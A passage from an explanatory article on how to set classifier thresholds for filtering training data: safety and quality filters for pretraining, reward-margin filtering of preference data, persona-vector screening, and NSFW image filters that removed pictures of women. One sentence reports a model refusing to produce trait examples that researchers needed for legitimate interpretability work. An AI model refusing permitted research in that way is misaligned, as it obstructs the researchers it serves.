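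The experiment is better evidence about random labelling errors than about small changes in the threshold. A random flip is as likely to restore an obviously medical token as a borderline one, whereas moving the threshold a little changes only the decisions on tokens that score close to it, many of which are ambiguous anyway.

It can also matter a lot when filtering starts. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter became around ten times less effective, measured again by the computation an unfiltered model would need. A strict threshold applied late in training could therefore achieve less than a lenient one applied from the start.

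### Better classifiers and better filters

Chen and colleagues' failed filter shows that the classifier with the best F1 can produce the worst filter. The threshold with the best F1 on labelled data might therefore be a poor choice as well.

Rathi and Radford found, more reassuringly, that better classifiers made better filters when they all removed the same amount of text. They compared classifiers whose F1 on validation data ranged from 0.794 to 0.856, setting each one's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens. Their final test set also came from the web collection they were filtering, whereas Chen and colleagues had used generated documents.

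Quality filtering provides a third case. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) scored web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained classifiers to recognise the top tenth. A language model with 302 million parameters did this with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for FastText. Yet models trained on FastText's selection averaged 62.2 on ten benchmarks, slightly more than the 61.6 for the language model's selection. A third classifier, trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages, was 99.5% accurate, but its selection gave an average of only 59.7. Almost any classifier can make that distinction, but a filter has to decide which of two web pages is more useful, which is much harder.

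A high F1 is therefore informative when the test examples resemble the corpus and the classifier is tested on the same sort of decision it will make as a filter. Chen and colleagues' documents did not resemble the corpus, even though they came from WMDP and MMLU, the same two benchmarks the team later used to test the trained models. There is little reason to trust a threshold tuned on a labelled sample that unrepresentative.

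### What sweeps of quality filters show

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two widely used datasets from 2024, chose strict cutoffs after training models on the alternatives. FineWeb-Edu used a classifier to rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and kept those rated 3 or higher. DCLM, which is both a benchmark and a dataset for language models, kept the top 10% of the documents that had passed earlier cleaning. Each chose one cutoff for all later users of the data, but more recent work casts doubt on whether one cutoff can suit every purpose and model size.

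#### The best threshold depends on the test

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues studied DCLM-style filters in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), a revision of a critique first posted in 2025. These filters use a classifier trained to tell a small set of trusted text from ordinary web text, and they keep the share of web documents that look most like the trusted set. The team trained 350-million-parameter models on different shares, using five trusted sets.

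On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, stricter filters generally gave better models. The exception was a trusted set of mathematical text, where the strictest filter did worse, probably because it selected documents that were too specialised. The team also measured how well the models predicted the trusted text itself. As the filter became stricter, these predictions first improved and then worsened for every trusted set except ARC-Easy's own questions. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

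So the same sweep recommends a very strict threshold to a developer who looks at the science test and a much more lenient one to a developer who looks at the loss. Nait Saada and colleagues explain the conflict with the formula for the score of an ideal classifier:

score = p<sub>trusted</sub> / (p<sub>trusted</sub> + p<sub>web</sub>)

p<sub>trusted</sub> is how likely a document is to occur in the trusted set, and p<sub>web</sub> is how likely it is to occur in the web text. A document can score highly because it is typical of the trusted set or because it is very unusual on the web. A strict threshold favours documents that are both, and drops good documents that resemble ordinary web pages. The team checked this by dividing one trusted set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting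 the lowest-scoring one.

The formula holds for any ideal classifier, including a safety classifier, trained on equal numbers of two kinds of examples. If such a classifier detects weapons text, its score measures how much more typical a document is of the hazardous examples than of the harmless ones the developers chose for comparison. Choosing different harmless examples can therefore change which documents cross a fixed threshold.

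#### The best threshold depends on the model's size

Mizrahi and colleagues kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a web corpus and trained models with a wide range of computing budgets. They measured the budgets in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations of training. Keeping 3% worked best below about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs and keeping 10% worked best around 10<sup>22</sup>. They expect 30% to be best beyond 10<sup>23</sup>. They summarise the trend as

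best share kept (in %) = 0.00004 × C<sup>0.25</sup>

where C is the number of FLOPs. By this formula, a developer with ten times the computation should keep about 1.8 times as much text.

The formula is more precise than the evidence supports. The team tested only four shares, and its scaling experiments stopped at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, so the recommendation for 10<sup>23</sup> is a projection. The formula applies to models whose size and training data grow together. When the team fixed the model's size and trained for longer, the best share grew much more slowly. Nait Saada and colleagues, who also worked at Apple, looked for the same relationship with their own filters and found no clear trend after accounting for noise.

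Other evidence still supports the general direction. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the best choice widens from the top three tiers of web quality to the top six as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a Stanford team applied five filters to about 670 million tokens of raw web text. The most lenient filter kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered datasets than on the raw text, and more training did not seem likely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five filters. The filters differ in type as well as strictness, so this isn't a true threshold sweep, but the result clearly reverses between small and large models.

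These studies give very different estimates of when filtering for quality stops being worthwhile. If Mizrahi and colleagues' formula is extended far beyond their experiments, the best share of data to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. The Stanford team projects that raw web text will overtake one standard filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs, roughly 25,000 times more computation. Some of the gap arises because Mizrahi and colleagues started with web text that had already been through some filtering. They also warn that their formula may fail as the share approaches 100%. Neither projection would give a developer much help in choosing a specific threshold for a large training run.

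#### What this means for a safety filter

A large model benefits from a lenient quality filter because it can extract useful information from poor text. The Stanford team tested an extreme case by adding web documents with their words in random order. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model improved with enough training, even when scrambled documents outnumbered normal ones two to one. The same ability might let a large model learn from fragments of weapons text that pass a safety filter.

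Rathi and Radford found no sign of this up to 1.8 billion parameters. The gap in medical knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Strict filtering reduced general performance in both their work and the quality studies. As models grow, a quality filter should probably become more lenient, while a safety filter may be able to stay strict. Developers should test whether loosening the threshold suits a filter for weapons text before carrying that trend over from quality filters.

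### What small models cannot show

Most threshold sweeps use small models. They provide fairly good evidence that removing text on a subject reduces knowledge of that subject, and that removing much more text eventually harms other abilities. They provide only weak evidence about the exact size of either effect or about small side effects on unrelated skills.

Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice medical questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones scored too low to reveal whether filtering had worked. They therefore used text loss for the threshold sweep and used the questions only on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they trained at the F1-maximising threshold. Their results show how the threshold affects a model's ability to predict medical papers, but not how many questions it would get right at, for example, a removal rate of 5% rather than 20%. Chen and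 colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. Their model scored 33.7% on a four-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%, so it had little knowledge to lose.

Noise can also hide the difference between neighbouring thresholds. Beam's developers test changes to their training recipe on a series of models of increasing size, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes "little signal" from those with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters (the parameters used for each token). By that standard, the 350-million-parameter models in the critique of quality filters are too small, and Rathi and Radford's 521-million-parameter models are only just large enough. Even with larger models, Beam's developers treat a change of less than 5% in computing efficiency as noise. These limits come from one architecture and won't carry over exactly, but they suggest that a sweep of small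 models can distinguish a removal rate of 3% from one of 50%, though probably not 5% from 6%.

Small experiments also tend to have an unrealistically large supply of fresh text. Keeping the top 10% of the corpus that Mizrahi and colleagues used leaves about 630 billion tokens, which is plenty for a small model. Large developers now train on more than 15 trillion, so they would have to repeat the filtered text more than twenty times. A threshold can therefore do very well in a small test but leave the full-size model short of data. Beam's developers shrink the dataset for their small models so that each one repeats its data about as often as the final model will. The same method would work for testing a safety threshold, at almost no extra expense.

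It is hardest to test whether dangerous knowledge behaves like medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used medicine as a stand-in, trained models of up to about a billion parameters and caution that their trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects. They leave comparing selection thresholds to future work. Rathi and Radford say that filtering may become more effective with model size only up to a point, after which a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. If so, a threshold that looks strict enough on a small model could be too lenient for a large one.

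## How much does it matter for fine-tuning and preference data?

Training on a small preference dataset takes hours rather than weeks, so researchers can repeat it at many thresholds. But a strict threshold may leave a small dataset with so few examples that the model gets worse for lack of data, however good the remaining examples are. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues, for example, could add to their filtered pretraining data from a larger pool, but a team with a few thousand comparisons from one country usually has no larger pool to draw on.

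### Reward margins

Developers call the answer marked as better in a preference pair "chosen" and the other one "rejected". Filters for such pairs usually rely on the reward margin:

margin = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

A positive margin means that the reward model ranks the two answers in the same order as the annotator did. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons, which turns the margin into a probability that the chosen answer is better:

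p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−margin</sup>)

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a margin of −2.2 gives 0.1. With a single reward model, a threshold on the margin is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the probability. The scale can differ between reward models. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared two reward models on the same datasets and found that one produced more large margins in both directions.

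A negative margin can mean that the annotator clicked the wrong answer, that the reward model is mistaken, or that the annotator wanted something most people do not. Developers have built filters based on each explanation, and these filters treat the same pair in opposite ways.

*When Data is the Algorithm* assumes that the label is usually at fault and drops every pair with a negative margin, which removes 20–30% of the pairs in four of its five datasets. The paper tests this filter by training two models on each dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the chosen answers and less likely to give the rejected ones. Filtering raised the average score on 14 benchmarks in all ten cases. The gains were modest, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but the models achieved them with less data.

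On another dataset, HelpSteer3, keeping only pairs with a positive margin raised the average by 0.7 points for one model and 0.4 for the other, but keeping only pairs above the 60th percentile of the margin lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points. The paper's explanation is that a large margin does not guarantee a good training signal if the labels point the wrong way or the data is skewed. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the reason here. Unless the margins were absolute values, the top 40% would almost certainly all be positive, so the stricter filter would have removed the reversed pairs too. It may have removed useful pairs with small margins, or it may have left too little data. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the filtered datasets differ in size.

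### Relabelling at 0.5

A filter can also relabel a pair by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where they collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained their main reward models on a curated set of 26 million.

In the large automatic stage of curation, the best reward model trained so far first scored each pair. Pairs were kept without another check if the model gave the existing label a probability above 0.5. A group of language models re-judged the rest, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. A second "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check on the labels.

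Liu and colleagues describe the first rule as requiring confidence above 0.5. This is less strict than it sounds, because a probability of 0.5 is a margin of zero. The rule therefore requires only that the reward model rank the answers in the same order as the label.

How well this works depends heavily on the scorer. Liu and colleagues had people judge samples of the kept and swapped pairs under several reward models:

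| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the swapped label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model (8 billion parameters) | 69% | 57% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Better scorers cut the share of bad labels among the kept pairs from 31% to 14%. These figures are averages over all the kept pairs, and labels that barely passed the threshold are probably wrong more often. Liu and colleagues could test this by reporting human agreement separately for pairs scored 0.5–0.6, 0.6–0.7 and so on. This would also show whether a higher threshold was worth having to re-judge more pairs.

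Relabelling needs a better scorer than dropping does, because dropping a good pair by mistake only removes one example, while swapping it trains the model on a false one. With the older Skywork model, 43% of the swaps would have gone against human judgment. With the full pipeline, adding about 14 million swapped pairs to the training data raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

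An earlier experiment suggests that most of the benefit came from improving the labels with human guidance rather than from applying the 0.5 rule. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds of curation twice, once with human guidance and once with only the 0.5 rule and language-model judges. In the last round, the human-guided data produced a score of 79.0, and adding swapped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the score was 74.2, and adding swapped pairs raised it by only 0.3. Uncurated data produced a score of 72.2.

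### A sweep with nine thresholds

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the pairs other developers would throw away. The researchers wanted reward models that reflect the preferences of people in particular countries. They started with a general-purpose "global" reward model and used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, often on controversial subjects. They reasoned that if the global model already ranked a pair as a Chilean annotator did, it would learn little about Chilean preferences from that pair.

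Oh and colleagues' filter therefore keeps a pair only if the global model's probability for the annotator's choice is *below* the threshold, so lower thresholds are stricter. In training, they gave less weight to the remaining pairs on which the global model and the annotator differed most.

They trained reward models for seven countries at nine thresholds. The table gives the models' average accuracy at picking the answer that people in the country preferred, where guessing would score 50%. The last column covers only the test pairs that the global model ranks incorrectly, so the global model scores zero there by definition.

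| Threshold | Pairs kept | Accuracy, all test pairs | Accuracy, pairs the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.67% | 45.55% | 53.70% |
| 0.20 | 17.96% | 49.76% | 51.02% |
| 0.30 | 24.72% | 54.72% | 49.35% |
| 0.40 | 32.11% | 57.83% | 42.99% |
| 0.50 | 40.82% | 60.98% | 36.87% |
| 0.60 | 50.13% | 62.47% | 31.40% |
| 0.70 | 58.45% | 63.73% | 28.98% |
| 0.80 | 66.59% | 61.93% | 22.25% |
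| 0.90 | 75.43% | 61.27% | 20.76% |
| Global model, no further training | – | 58.55% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on all pairs | 100% | 62.12% | 27.37% |

#### Is the method robust?

Oh and colleagues' results depend heavily on the threshold, although they conclude that their method is "robust across a wide range" of thresholds, from 0.10 to 0.90. In their table, accuracy on the full set of test pairs varies by 18 points. At the four strictest thresholds, training made the reward model worse than it was at the start, and at the two strictest its accuracy fell below chance. Only thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70 beat ordinary training on the full set.

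Any threshold between 0.50 and 0.90 would avoid a severe drop in accuracy, which stays within 2.8 points across that range. But the tuned version beats ordinary training by only 1.3 points in the main results, which average three training runs, so a threshold that is slightly off can easily cancel the benefit of filtering.

Performance "varies smoothly", as stated in the table's caption, so a developer can find a good threshold by testing a few values, but the choice can still matter.

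Oh and colleagues also suggest that lower thresholds can serve stronger cultural alignment and higher ones broader use. The last column partly supports this, since stricter filters did better on the pairs that the global model gets wrong. But even the strictest filter reached only 54% on those pairs, barely better than guessing, and it sharply reduced accuracy on the others.

#### Why did strict filtering do so much damage?

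Too little training data is probably not the main cause of the poor results at thresholds of 0.30 and below, though Oh and colleagues attribute them to it. A model trained on too few new examples should stay close to its starting score of 58.55%, but this one fell to 45.55%.

The two accuracy columns suggest a different explanation. Together they imply that the trained model was right on only about 40% of the pairs the global model had ranked correctly when the threshold was 0.10, compared with about 88% at 0.70. The strictest filter keeps only pairs on which the global model confidently disagrees with the annotator. If every training example contradicts a model's confident ranking, the model may learn to reverse its rankings in general, including the correct ones.

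This got worse when Oh and colleagues filtered without the protective weights. Average accuracy was 46.87%, 15 points below ordinary training, although they describe the result as "slightly worse".

Repetition may have added to the damage. Training was capped at 1,024 steps, and if every run reached the cap, a model given a tenth as much data would have trained on each example ten times as often. Moving the threshold changed the number of examples, the kind of examples and how often they were repeated.

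#### One threshold for seven countries

The average also hides differences between countries. The best threshold was 0.50 for Canada, 0.60 for Mexico and New Zealand, 0.70 for Chile and Israel, 0.80 for South Africa and 0.90 for Australia. Much of this variation is probably noise, though it could also mean that each country needs its own threshold. Every Mexican result in the sweep matches a whole number of correct answers out of 122, which suggests a test set of that size and a single training run per threshold. Mexican accuracy fell from 68.85% at 0.60 to 58.20% at 0.80, a difference of only 13 pairs.

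Oh and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they chose the 0.70 threshold by its test accuracy, that accuracy is a little inflated, because the highest of nine noisy results tends to be one that noise pushed up.

The filter was also less useful with a second, larger global model, Tülu 3. Filtering and weighting together gave an average accuracy of 61.36%, or 61.79% after tuning, while ordinary training gave 62.86% and no further training gave 62.55%. A developer who applied the first model's threshold of 0.70 to the second would have no good reason to expect an improvement.

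### Quantity and quality change together

When there is no larger pool to top up from, a developer can still separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having different data. This takes a third model, trained on a random subset with as many examples as the filter keeps. Then:

effect of quantity = random subset − all data

effect of selection = filtered data − random subset

Oh and colleagues ran this control at a threshold of 0.70, with three random subsets per country and the same weighting in every run. Average accuracy was 61.13% with all the pairs, 60.26% with a random 58.45% of them, and 63.73% with the 58.45% that the filter selected. The filtered pairs therefore gave accuracy 3.5 points higher than a random subset of the same size. A comparison with the full dataset alone would have understated the filter's effect as 2.6 points, because using fewer pairs lowered accuracy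 by 0.9 points.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model selects useful pairs, although the random subsets did better in South Africa. But the control was run at only one threshold, the best of the nine. Running it at 0.10 would have directly tested the claim about insufficient data. If a random tenth of the pairs had also produced accuracy near 45%, the cause would be the amount of data, whereas accuracy still near 58% would mean the cause was how the pairs were selected.

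A developer can build a random control for every threshold simply by shuffling the dataset once and taking the first 10%, 20% and so on, to match the share the filter keeps. Repeating this with a few different shuffles shows how much the results vary by chance. All the models should train for the same number of steps, so that differences in training length don't affect the comparison. Examples in a smaller subset will then repeat more often, but equally often in the filtered and random subsets of the same size.

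A random subset has roughly the same mix of subjects as the full dataset, but a filtered subset may not. If a filter happens to keep a larger share of mathematics examples, a model trained on the filtered data may do better on a mathematics test for that reason alone. This is a real effect of the filter, but it is weak evidence that the reward scores identify better pairs. To test whether they do, a developer can sample randomly within each subject, taking as many examples as the filter kept there.

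Training on a random 40% of the pairs would have been a sufficient control for the HelpSteer3 result. If that had also lowered the average by about a point, the strict margin threshold would have done no harm beyond discarding data. If it had lowered the average by less, pairs with large margins would be worse training data than typical pairs, which would be more surprising.

The missing control is less of a problem for the filters that removed only negative margins. Models trained on the filtered data improved despite having less data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the gains. Shorter training could still explain them if the models trained on the full datasets had trained for too long.

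The Skywork experiments suggest that quantity matters little when the labels are poor. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model that Liu and colleagues had started with. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million in the mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times larger. Discarding a large share of such a dataset may do almost no harm to the reward model, though the same would not be true of a dataset with a few hundred pairs from one country.

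### When the annotators differ

Some filters score the people who labelled the answer pairs instead of the pairs themselves. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses labels from ordinary chatbot users who are occasionally asked to pick the better of two answers. Some users read both answers, while others click at random to get on with their work.

Cai and Li's method shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often. If they would do so a fraction μ of the time, a user with attentiveness *a* between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

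1/2 + *a* × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 98% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time. After 50 choices, the two are easy to tell apart. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices and keep the labels of the most attentive users.

They tested this with 400 simulated users. In most experiments they kept the top 80%, and in the main ones this raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by one to six percentage points. Keeping 80% worked best when average attentiveness was 0.75, but a stricter filter did better when the average was 0.5. In every population they tried, an intermediate threshold gave the best results.

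A team that copies the 80% figure is therefore assuming that its users are about as careful as the simulated ones. An absolute cutoff on attentiveness would adapt to the population. Cai and Li describe one that keeps users who are very likely to exceed a chosen level of attentiveness. The developer still has to choose that level, and a level that works for 400 users might leave too little data if there are only 40.

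One test works as an accidental random control. When both answers come from the same model, μ is 0.5 and every user picks either side half the time, so the method cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. Keeping the "top 80%" then removes a fifth of the users at random, and the win rate stayed at 59%. With answers from two very different models, the same filter raised the win rate from 58% to 64%. In this setting, losing a fifth of the data did no visible harm, so most of the gain must have come from selecting better annotators.

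The test conditions were favorable because the same reward model supplied the simulated users' careful choices and judged which trained model won. Real users might disagree with the reward model, pay attention to some prompts and not others, or prefer the weaker model's style. The simulation is good evidence that the best threshold depends on the population, but its specific shares are not a guide for real products.

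### Labelling everything instead of removing some of it

A threshold can also turn scores into labels without removing any data. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this for image and video generators, for which developers often have a rating of each output rather than comparisons between pairs of outputs. Outputs rated at or above the threshold, typically the median rating, become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones.

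The choice of a single threshold is an approximation. Bai and colleagues start from a standard training goal, which is to earn high ratings without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution makes an output more likely only if its reward exceeds a baseline for its prompt:

baseline(x) = β × log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and β controls how strongly training discourages changes to the model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can calculate it for a real image generator. Bai and colleagues replace the separate baseline for each prompt with one number for the whole dataset.

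A single median threshold can mislabel images when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose pictures of a single apple usually score around 0.8, pictures of a crowded street score around 0.4, and the median is 0.6. A mediocre picture of an apple becomes a positive example, and even the best picture of a crowded street may become a negative one. If the dataset contains several images per prompt, using a separate median for each prompt would avoid much of this problem. Like any relative threshold, the median also rejects a fixed share of the data, here half, even if all of it is good.

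Bai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across several generators and five reward models, so the approximation can work well in practice. They also give more weight to outputs whose scores are far from the threshold, which reduces the influence of doubtful labels. Because every example stays in the dataset, moving the threshold changes the balance between positive and negative examples but not the amount of data. A sweep over thresholds would still need to account for the change in balance.

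### Screening for unwanted behaviour

The scores so far measure how good an answer is. A developer may instead want to know whether a fine-tuning example would teach the model a bad habit, such as flattering users or making things up. One way to score this is with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) that track a character trait.

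Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the standard recipe. They instruct a model to answer questions in a way that shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to answer in a way that does not. For each answer they average the activations at one layer of the network. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

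Zeng and colleagues use these vectors to study models, not to filter data, but the step from one to the other is short. A filter can run the model on a training example, average the activations over the response to get *h*, and measure how far *h* points in the direction of *v*:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

A high projection suggests that the example resembles the model's sycophantic answers. The filter then flags everything above a threshold.

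These projections have no natural cutoff, because they are not probabilities and zero does not mean that the trait is absent. Their size depends on the model and the layer, and may also depend on the subject of the text. A filter can reduce the influence of the subject by subtracting the projection of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The score then measures how much more sycophantic the training example is than the model's answer. The developer still has to choose a cutoff for this difference, and labelled examples are the most direct way to find one.

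Some traits may be impossible to score. One of the two models that Zeng and colleagues studied, gpt-oss-20b, refused to generate answers when the instructions contained the word "evil". Without those answers there was nothing to subtract, so the method failed. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. A developer who screens for dangerous traits could easily run into the same problem, because well-behaved models are the most likely to refuse to produce examples of them.

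#### Why the random control matters even more here

When a developer filters for quality, removing poor examples can help the model, but having less data usually hurts it. When the fine-tuning data teaches a bad habit, having less data may also help. The model may learn the habit less strongly even if the developer removes examples at random, so almost any filter could appear to work.

Suppose that a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples gives sycophantic answers 20% of the time. Removing half of the examples with a persona-vector filter lowers the rate to 8%, while removing half at random lowers it to 14%. Training on less data then accounts for six of the filter's 12 percentage points of improvement, and using the persona vector to choose which examples to remove accounts for the other six. If random removal also lowered the rate to 8%, filtering by the persona-vector scores would be no better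 than random removal.

Without random controls, a threshold sweep becomes more misleading as the threshold gets stricter. As the filter removes more data, the model moves back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning, which may have been good. Bad behaviour could therefore fall steadily across the sweep and lead the developer to choose the strictest setting. The developer should also check that the model still learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, since removing all the data would prevent the model from learning either good or bad behaviour from it.

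#### Thresholds in the test itself

Researchers often measure behaviour by having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 and then counting the answers beyond a cutoff. This second threshold can change how effective the filter appears. Suppose filtering moves many answers from a sycophancy score of 75 to 65. The filter looks very successful if answers count as sycophantic at 70, but appears to have done nothing if they count at 60. Excluding incoherent answers can have a similar effect if filtering changes how many answers are incoherent.

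Zeng and colleagues sorted 53 traits into groups by how strongly a model showed each trait by default and how much the persona vector could increase it. They counted a trait as natural if its default score was at least 70 and the vector added no more than 10 points. To see how much the groups depended on these cutoffs, they repeated the sorting with 65 and 75 in place of 70, and with 5 and 15 in place of 10. They advise reading the groups as coarse categories rather than precise classifications of each trait.

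This check requires no new training or answers, so there is little reason to leave it out. It would be stronger if it varied both cutoffs at once. It also doesn't reveal every problem with the rules. For example, a trait with a default score of 72 that gains 12 points fits none of the numerical definitions.

They also compared their judge with a second one on three traits and found similar trends. This supports conclusions about whether a trait rises or falls, but it is weaker support for the cutoffs. Two judges can show the same trend even if one scores every answer five points higher, which is enough to move a trait past the cutoff of 70. In a filtering experiment, reporting the average score alongside the count would help. In the example above, the average would show a drop of up to 10 points regardless of the cutoff.

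## What else does a strict threshold remove?

The acceptable examples that a filter wrongly discards tend to resemble the unwanted content, so a strict threshold can remove much of one harmless subject and almost none of another. The false positive rate doesn't show this difference because it is an average over all the acceptable examples. The best-documented cases come from image generators, whose developers filtered out sexual and violent pictures and then found that they had also lost many ordinary pictures of people, especially women.

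### DALL·E 2

OpenAI set the filter thresholds for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, to favour recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI tested the effect of its filters by training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model produced fewer explicit and violent pictures, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

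OpenAI then counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Only bias would make the extra removals mistakes, and caption counts cannot separate the two causes. But since most of the discarded images were within policy, mistakes probably explain a good part of the gap.

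The gap also looks too small to explain the pictures of executives. If the captions had mentioned women and men equally often, filtering would have left about 91 mentions of women for every 100 of men. Perhaps the imbalance was worse in some kinds of picture, or the generator amplified it. OpenAI gives no counts for the prompt, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

### Reweighting the remaining images

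OpenAI kept its thresholds but changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It explains the idea with an example dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two cats remain for every dog. Counting each dog twice during training restores the balance.

Nobody had labelled the real dataset with every group that the filters might affect, so OpenAI estimated the weights automatically. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. The odds became the image's weight:

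weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data. The classifier should therefore give a dog a probability of 0.6, for a weight of 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

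This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule. Every image that passed the filter is more common in the filtered data by the same factor, so the classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could pick up broad categories without learning exactly which images the filter had removed.

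With the new weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" both shrank to about 1%. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures became more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. But reweighting cannot bring back the missing images. If a filter removes nearly every picture of women at the beach, much of the extra weight goes to other pictures of women, and the model still learns little about beaches.

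### Narrower filters in DALL·E 3

For the next version, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. It relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI wanted more training data. It also wanted to reduce the model's bias against generating images of women, which arose because the broad filter for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of them. OpenAI describes the change to the broad filters as lowering the threshold, which must mean making them less strict, since the dataset grew.

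Narrower categories make sense because a photograph of a swimmer is easier to confuse with sexual imagery in general than with graphic sexualization. But they also miss more unwanted images, and an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce racy pictures. OpenAI could tolerate some misses because the system had other safeguards, including prompt checks and a classifier for finished pictures.

OpenAI does not report how much the change helped. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so something besides the training filter also influenced who appeared.

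### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had less room to miss unwanted images because it publishes its models, and users can remove any safeguards added after training. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not learn to draw both children and pornography, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Mostaque also made OpenAI's argument that it is easier to add content to a model later than to remove it.

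Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, with a LAION classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a limit of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. Users soon complained that people had become harder to generate. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset. It said that version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

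According to the model's documentation on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, Stability AI trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the limit at 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98, which replaced a very strict filter with a very lenient one. If the scores were roughly calibrated, about nine in ten images scored 0.9 would be unsafe, so the new limit must also have admitted many unsafe images that the old one had excluded.

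According to Stability AI, version 2.1 drew people better, but it also had more data and more training, either of which could have helped. Training a second copy for the same 155,000 steps with the threshold at 0.1, and the data otherwise chosen in the same way, would have isolated the effect of the filter.

Comparing version 2.0 with version 1 is even less informative, because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque blamed this type of change, rather than filtering, for the loss of celebrities and artists' styles. Version 2.0 also used only images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, and this second threshold could have removed pictures of people. Stability AI's account is good evidence that the strict filter removed many pictures of people from the data, but weak evidence of how much this alone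 damaged the generated pictures.

### Measuring errors by group

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers on photographs that contained nothing explicit, so every flag was a false positive. All three classifiers flagged women more often than men.

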